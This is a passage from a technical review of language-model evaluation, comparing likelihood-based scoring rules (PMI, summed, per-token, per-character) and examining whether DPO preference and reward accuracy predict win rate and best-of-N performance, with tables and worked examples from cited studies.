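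### Three scoring rules on the same menu

Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, used PMI alongside the two likelihood scores in a task based on a board game. The prompt gives the model two lists of ten objects and identifies one object from each list, say a grapefruit and a faucet, as a secret pair. The model must help another player find the pair by sending one option from a fixed menu, such as "about the size of a football". The options on a menu can differ in length by a factor of two. For PMI, the neutral prompt shows the same menu in the same order but leaves out the objects. Huynh rejected an earlier version that also left out the menu, because a model's preferences among the options depend on whether the prompt lists them.

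The three rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. Huynh doesn't say how the two figures differ. They could come from two comparisons between rules or from the study's two prompts, one of which adds a sentence saying that the other player will consider every possible pair. Either way, the formula probably mattered more than the wording, since adding that sentence left 83.4% of choices unchanged. However, three rules have more chances to disagree than two prompts.

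Huynh scored each chosen option by how well it would single out the pair, from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best. Choosing at random scores 0.459. The table shows results for five of the seven models on 125 items about size.

| Model | PMI | Summed | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 0.654 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.561 | 0.598 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.498 | 0.555 | 0.543 |
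| Qwen3-8B base | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.493 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.601 |

Under every scoring rule, Qwen3-8B ranks first, both base models in the study are statistically indistinguishable from random choice, and every model's choices depend on the particular item, not just on a general preference for certain options. But OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-0.6B are indistinguishable from random choice only under PMI. OLMo ranks sixth of the seven models under PMI and third under per-token scoring.

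In some items, the option that best singles out the pair describes it poorly. As this conflict grew, no model's score changed reliably under PMI, but under the other two rules, scores rose reliably in five of the fourteen combinations of model and rule. Huynh reports that the result depends on the rule and treats PMI as primary because that choice was fixed in advance. Fixing it in advance protects well against choosing the rule with the most flattering results, but it doesn't make PMI the right one.

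### Characters, tokens and one rule per task

Another option is to divide an answer's log-likelihood by its number of characters. "Himself" and "herself" have the same number of letters, as do "only" and "even", so the per-character score always ranks those pairs the same way as the summed score, however the tokenizer splits the words. It doesn't help with "not playing" against "playing", because the right sentence has more characters as well as more tokens.

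Evaluators often change the scoring rule from one multiple-choice task to another. *Dual-Objective Language Models* (Samuel and Charpentier, 2025) follows OLMES, an evaluation standard that specifies prompt formats and normalization. The paper uses the version in which the model scores the text of each answer rather than its letter, because that version suits small models better.

| Score | Tasks |
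|---|---|
| Log-likelihood per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa |
| PMI, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA |
| Summed log-likelihood | BLiMP (not part of OLMES) |

Fixing the scoring rule for each task in advance keeps evaluators from picking a different one for each model, so models remain comparable on a given task. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, one model in the study scored 28.6 on ARC-Easy and 5.7 on ARC-Challenge. The two tests use different scoring rules, so the gap may not reflect difficulty alone.

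Papers can also score the same test differently. For BLiMP, Oba and Sugawara (2026) use length-normalized log-likelihood in *CxMP*, while Samuel and Charpentier use the sum. This difference alone can change a model's accuracy by more than ten points, as it did for the reflexive pronouns, so BLiMP figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### Candidates of equal length

Summed and per-token scores rank candidates identically when all candidates have the same number of tokens, as the last two rows of the first table show. "Which girls ran?" and the ungrammatical "Which ran girls?" contain the same words, and the two scores gave identical accuracies for every model that Sindlinger and colleagues tested.

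In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) trained models to recognize whether a text came from a full-precision model or from one whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 4 bits. They scored answers such as "16-bit" by summed log-likelihood and gave all candidates the same format and token length, so the score's bias toward short answers could not affect the result. The lengths have to match in the tokenizer of the model being tested.

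A score can still be biased when the candidates have equal length. "16-bit" may be a more common phrase than "4-bit", in which case PMI could still rank the candidates differently. Summed and per-token scores can also agree without either being a good measure of grammar. On the word-order pairs, the smallest of Sindlinger's models had an accuracy of 21.8% under both.

Swapping roles also helps control for a bias toward one name. Oba and Sugawara test whether models can identify what a sentence implies. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", the model should score "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna" higher than the same sentence with "Nancy". A second item swaps the two names throughout, which makes "Nancy" the right answer. A model that always scores "Gianna" higher, because the name is common or has more tokens, gets only one of the two items right.

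Their comparison with GPT-5 is harder to interpret because the researchers scored the models differently. They scored the open models by likelihood but prompted GPT-5 for a judgement, since its probabilities aren't available. GPT-5 does well on most of the sentence types, while open models with 70 billion parameters still struggle with some. Prompting the open models as well would show how much of this gap comes from the scoring method.

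### Why these controls don't carry over to long responses

Test sentences are deliberately short and simple. The 300 Ukrainian vocative pairs use only eight sentence frames, and Babarytskyi and colleagues warn that a model might treat the same form differently in a longer sentence. Two answers to an open-ended question can differ by hundreds of tokens, so a result about one extra token shows the direction of the length effect but not its size.

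An evaluator can't easily make long responses equal in length. Cutting the longer one may remove the part that people preferred, and padding the shorter one makes it worse. Keeping only the pairs that already match would control for length, but it would drop any pairs in which people preferred the longer response because it was more thorough.

PMI probably also measures something different for long answers. A short answer such as "a platypus" reveals little about the question, so replacing the question with the neutral prompt changes the answer's probability substantially. A 300-token answer about choosing a VPN reveals its subject in the first sentence. After that, the model can predict much of the text from the response itself, and the two log-likelihoods in the PMI formula change by similar amounts. The score then depends mostly on the opening and the few later tokens that are still hard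 to predict without the question, even if the quality of the answer depends on the rest of the text.

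## Whether preference accuracy predicts what a model writes

In all the tests so far, the evaluator supplied the responses. Users of a chat model read responses that the model samples itself, and high accuracy on supplied pairs doesn't guarantee that the sampled responses are good. Studies that measured both accuracy and writing quality found that they improved together in some conditions and moved in opposite directions in others.

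### The case for each accuracy

Chen and colleagues argue for likelihood accuracy because users read text sampled from the trained model, not from the ratio. If the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, it will produce the rejected response more often, however much training has improved the ratio. This is correct as a claim about those two responses.

One argument for using the implicit reward is that the DPO loss optimizes it, so reward accuracy on held-out pairs shows whether the training carried over to new data. It is also the relevant score when a DPO model labels or selects text. Lin and colleagues used implicit rewards to label new training pairs, and *RMGAP* uses them to pick the best of four responses. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between two implicit rewards to choose which pairs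 to train on. Yang and colleagues also point out that a wrong likelihood ranking can be an intended effect of the KL penalty rather than a failure of training.

Each side is right about a different use of the model, but neither accuracy measures the quality of sampled responses. Chen and colleagues don't recommend likelihood accuracy as a measure of model quality, and they note that a model could learn to classify preference pairs very well and still write poor text.

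### How accuracy can rise while the responses get worse

A dataset pair may contain two responses that the model would almost never write. If their probabilities are $10^{-60}$ and $10^{-63}$, swapping these probabilities has no visible effect on the model's output, which depends on where the rest of the probability goes. In an invented example, a model can give three responses to a prompt, and only A and B are in the preference data.

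| Response | Preferred to the comparison model's response | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| B (rejected) | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| C (not in the data) | 30% | 50% | 85% |

Before training, the model ranks the pair incorrectly by likelihood. After training, it ranks the pair correctly by both likelihood and implicit reward, and the DPO loss (with $\beta=0.1$) has fallen from 0.693 to 0.640. But the win rate has dropped from 49% to 36.5%, because most of the probability that A and B lost went to C. Real DPO runs can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

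Taking the pairs from the model's own samples would remove this problem, but accuracy still might not predict how good the model's responses are. Accuracy on such pairs measures whether the more probable of two samples tends to be the better one. A model that writes only excellent responses might rank them no better than chance and still have a very high win rate.

### Win rate as the evaluation grounded in preference data

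Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the only evaluation of a generative model that preference data can justify without further assumptions. They set two requirements. First, if the model and its competitor each give one fixed response to a single prompt, the evaluation must increase with the probability that people prefer the model's response. Second, if a model behaves like one model some of the time and like another the rest of the time, its value must be the average of their values, weighted by how often it behaves like each. The same averaging must hold over prompts and over the competitor's responses.

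The result follows quickly, because any model can be described as a mixture of models that each give a single response. The evaluation must therefore have the form

$$W(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[h\left(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\right)\right],$$

where $y_0$ is the competitor's response and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. With $h(p)=p$, this is the ordinary win rate. Preference accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the averaging requirement because it weights pairs by how often they occur in the dataset, not by how often the model would write the responses.

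This proof depends mainly on the averaging requirement, which not everyone has to accept. Someone who wants a model to give varied answers to the same prompt would reject it, since variety is a property of many samples together. The proof also applies only to models that generate text, not to DPO models that rank other systems' responses.

Using win rate also leaves a choice of scale. Applying a strictly increasing function to the score never changes preference accuracy, but the choice of $h$ can change which model wins. Suppose one model's responses beat a competitor's 60% of the time on every prompt, and a second model's beat the same competitor's 90% of the time on half the prompts and 25% on the other half. The first model has the higher win rate, 60% against 57.5%. But the second model has the higher average of $h(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ over prompts, 0.55 against 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry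 model, comparing these averages amounts to comparing average rewards.

### A model that recognizes cycles it cannot find

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* includes an experiment in which reward accuracy almost completely fails to predict what a model generates. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every graph. The researchers gave Pythia-1B prompts that each described a graph with at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response used an order that doesn't.

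After training, the language model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the language model didn't generate a single correct cycle, even for the graphs in its training set.

A theorem in the paper explains how this is possible. Let $q$ be the probability that the reference model gives a correct response to some prompt. Multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, for any $\delta>0$, and then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling affects all responses equally, so every correct response now has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Reward accuracy is 100%, but the probability of generating a correct response is

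$$\frac{q\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1+q\left(e^{\delta/\beta}-1\right)}\;\le\;q\,e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

With $q=10^{-12}$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.5$, correct responses become 148 times as probable, but the model would still need about seven billion samples on average to produce one. With a smaller $\delta$, accuracy is still perfect, but the probability of a correct response rises even less.

Perfect likelihood accuracy means that every correct response is more probable than every incorrect one, so the most probable response must be correct. Perfect reward accuracy doesn't guarantee this. But even with perfect likelihood accuracy, ordinary sampling could produce incorrect responses nearly every time. For example, a graph might have ten points and only one cycle that passes through all of them. The points can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and 20 of these describe the cycle, because it can start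 at any point and run in either direction. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over all the orders, but makes each of those 20 slightly more probable than the rest, has perfect likelihood accuracy and finds the cycle about once in 181,000 attempts.

The paper uses this result to reject the explanation that implicit rewards are weak because they have to learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. It attributes the weakness to their dependence on particular tokens instead. The model is small, and the task was chosen because generating an answer is much harder than checking one. In ordinary chat, the starting model can usually write an acceptable answer already, so a failure this complete is unlikely.

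### Accuracy and win rate during DPO training

Chen and colleagues measured how likelihood accuracy and win rate change together in Pythia-2.8B. In one experiment, they followed checkpoints through a single pass of DPO training on HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge determined the win rate. Both measures rose while the model's weights were still close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

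The other experiment varied the strength of the reference term. In the notation used earlier, the modified loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(\delta_\theta+\gamma c)\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of nats by which the reference model favors the rejected response. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference. Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2, for five passes each, and compared the best model from each run. Again, accuracy and win rate rose together near the starting weights and moved in opposite directions further away.

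Changing $\gamma$ has this effect because it changes each pair's weight in the gradient. If the reference model gets a pair wrong by $c$ nats, training starts at $\delta_\theta=-c$, where the pair's weight is $\sigma(\beta(1-\gamma)c)$. With $c=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.73 at $\gamma=0$, 0.50 at $\gamma=1$ and 0.27 at $\gamma=2$. A weaker reference term (smaller $\gamma$) therefore gives more weight to wrongly ranked pairs, which raises accuracy but can also move the model further from its starting point. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

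A rise in accuracy was a good sign early in training and a bad sign later, and accuracy alone doesn't show which stage a checkpoint has reached. The test loss doesn't show this either, because it was still falling when the win rate declined. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, such as win rate.

This evidence comes from one small model and one dataset. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points. The early correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since any two quantities that improve during training will correlate across checkpoints. Chen and colleagues compared win rate only with likelihood accuracy, so their experiments can't show whether reward accuracy would have predicted win rate better.

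Other papers also report the later decline. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that raising the likelihood of the better responses, or widening their lead over the worse ones, didn't reliably improve the model's chance of beating GPT-3.5-Turbo. A very large lead could lower that chance, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimization for DPO, IPO and SLiC in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

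### From an accurate reward to a better model

Reward accuracy could still help predict which reward model will train the best language model. Liu and colleagues tested this for RM-Bench with four explicit reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series and the language models trained with them by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on RM-Bench correlated at 0.55 with the language models' performance on math, code and safety tasks ($p=0.07$), compared with 0.21 for accuracy on RewardBench ($p=0.51$).

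The data can't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the relationship is strong. The $p$-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four models in three task areas. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, and the interval for RewardBench would overlap most of it. Liu and colleagues also used accuracy on the "hard" pairs for math and safety but on the same-style pairs for code. They give reasons, but a different choice could have produced a different correlation.

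In a larger test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so accuracy was at best a weak predictor of improvement.

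Their theory explains why some ranking errors do no harm. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the raw score $z_t(y)$ from which the language model computes a response's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}z_t(y)=\pi_t(y)\left[r(y)-V_t\right],$$

where $V_t$ is the average reward of the model's current responses. A response with a reward below this average loses ground wherever exactly it ranks, and a very improbable response hardly affects training at all. Some errors even help. If a mediocre response is much more probable than the best one, an accurate reward can make the model settle on the mediocre response for a long time, while a reward that wrongly treats it as bad lets the model find the best one sooner.

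Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize an error when every rejected response has a below-average reward. This version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy. Weighting each example by the probability the language model assigned to its responses didn't reliably help, so they concluded that improbable responses aren't a main cause of the weak correlation.

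That conclusion depends on the choice of score. The test weighted each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, partly to avoid a bias against long responses. If two 200-token responses have geometric means of 0.6 and 0.5, their weights differ by a factor of 1.2, but the model is about $7\times10^{15}$ times as likely to generate the first. Weights this similar can hardly separate responses the model might write from those it never will, so the test is weak evidence against the explanation.

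An experiment by Zhang and Ranganath shows that even perfect accuracy may not help. They trained Pythia-2.8B on preferences either from a judge model that they treated as the truth or from an imperfect judge that was 80% accurate on one dataset and 85% on another. They then measured win rates with the true judge. In the 24 settings where only the judge differed, the perfect judge produced the higher win rate nine times. Many of the differences are small compared with their errors, but they show no sign that perfect accuracy helped. How well each run had minimized its training loss predicted the win rate much better, which suggests that optimization difficulties affected the win rate more than the judge's quality did.

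### Choosing the best of several samples

A score affects the output directly when a system generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, Chegini and Feizi (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B write solutions to math problems and used the per-token likelihood under the much larger Qwen2.5-32B to choose among them. The table compares this with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. MATH has harder problems than GSM8K.

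| Samples | GSM8K, likelihood | GSM8K, majority | MATH, likelihood | MATH, majority | MATH, a correct sample exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.6% | 74.0% | 55.8% | 56.6% | 71.0% |
| 16 | 80.5% | 77.7% | 53.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| 32 | 80.7% | 79.7% | 52.6% | 63.0% | 83.8% |

On MATH, choosing the sample with the highest likelihood gave slightly worse results when there were more samples, even though they included a correct solution more often. The drop of 3.2 points on 500 problems could be partly noise, but the extra samples clearly did not help. Pairwise accuracy can miss this kind of failure because it averages over all pairs, whereas best-of-N depends on the highest-scoring sample. Suppose 2% of a model's samples are wrong solutions with exceptionally high likelihood. At least one would appear in 15% of sets of eight and 48% of sets of 32, and best-of-N would select one whenever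 any appeared. Few random pairs would contain one, so they would have little effect on pairwise accuracy.

Scoring short pieces of the solution worked much better. At each step, the small model generated several 20-token continuations, and the system kept the one the large model scored highest. With 32 candidates, this raised accuracy on MATH to 67.4%. Subtracting the small model's per-token log-likelihood from the large model's raised it to 68.8%. Over five math benchmarks, the subtraction improved accuracy by an average of 2.8 points for the Qwen models and 2.2 points for a pair of Llama models. This difference in log-likelihood resembles a reference ratio, with the small model that generated the text as the reference, and neither model had to be trained for the purpose.

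Accuracy fell sharply when Chegini and Feizi applied the subtracted score to complete solutions, so the timing of the score mattered more than its formula. Scoring short pieces can steer the model away from an error before the rest of the solution builds on it, while scoring complete solutions only allows a choice among those already written.

The pieces were of equal length because dividing the score by length hadn't removed the length bias. The large model gave longer reasoning steps a higher likelihood per token, probably because the later tokens of a step are easier to predict. A summed score would favor shorter steps, so neither score is reliable for comparing steps of different lengths.

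### Ranking and writing measured on the same models

Haldar and colleagues trained language models on ranked lists of five responses, then measured how well the models ranked responses and how well they wrote them. They trained on 1,675 prompts and tested the ranking on 369 others, scoring each response by its likelihood per token. An explicit reward model determined the correct order. To measure win rates, they had each trained model and its base model answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini chose the better answer.

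The table includes two versions of their method, one based on reverse KL divergence and one on total variation distance, and two earlier methods for ranked data. The accuracy is for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose base model ranks 48.6% of pairs correctly.

| Training method | Accuracy, Qwen 1.5B | Win rate, Qwen 1.5B | Win rate, Gemma 2B | Win rate, Llama 3B | Win rate, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 56.6% | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
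| Total variation | 55.4% | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| PL-DPO | 52.2% | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9% | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |

For Qwen 1.5B, the two methods with the highest accuracy also have the highest win rates, so accuracy was a useful rough guide. It was less useful for choosing between those two. Reverse KL has slightly higher accuracy, but total variation's win rate is 11 points higher, a gap far larger than the sampling error from 805 prompts. The order of the earlier methods also differs between accuracy and win rate, although their accuracies are too close to tell apart.

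A higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will beat its base model. Haldar and colleagues report that every method improved the rank correlation of every model they trained, yet Llama 8B trained with PL-DPO won only 48.6% of its comparisons with the base model, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

The very high win rates are easier to achieve than they look, because the base models had never been trained to follow instructions. A model can improve a lot by learning to answer the question and then stop, and its accuracy at ranking finished responses may barely reflect that improvement. The win rates aren't corrected for length, though the judge was instructed not to prefer an answer merely for being longer. The losses train the implicit reward, but the ranking test uses likelihood per token, so the results don't show whether total variation would have ranked first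 on reward accuracy.
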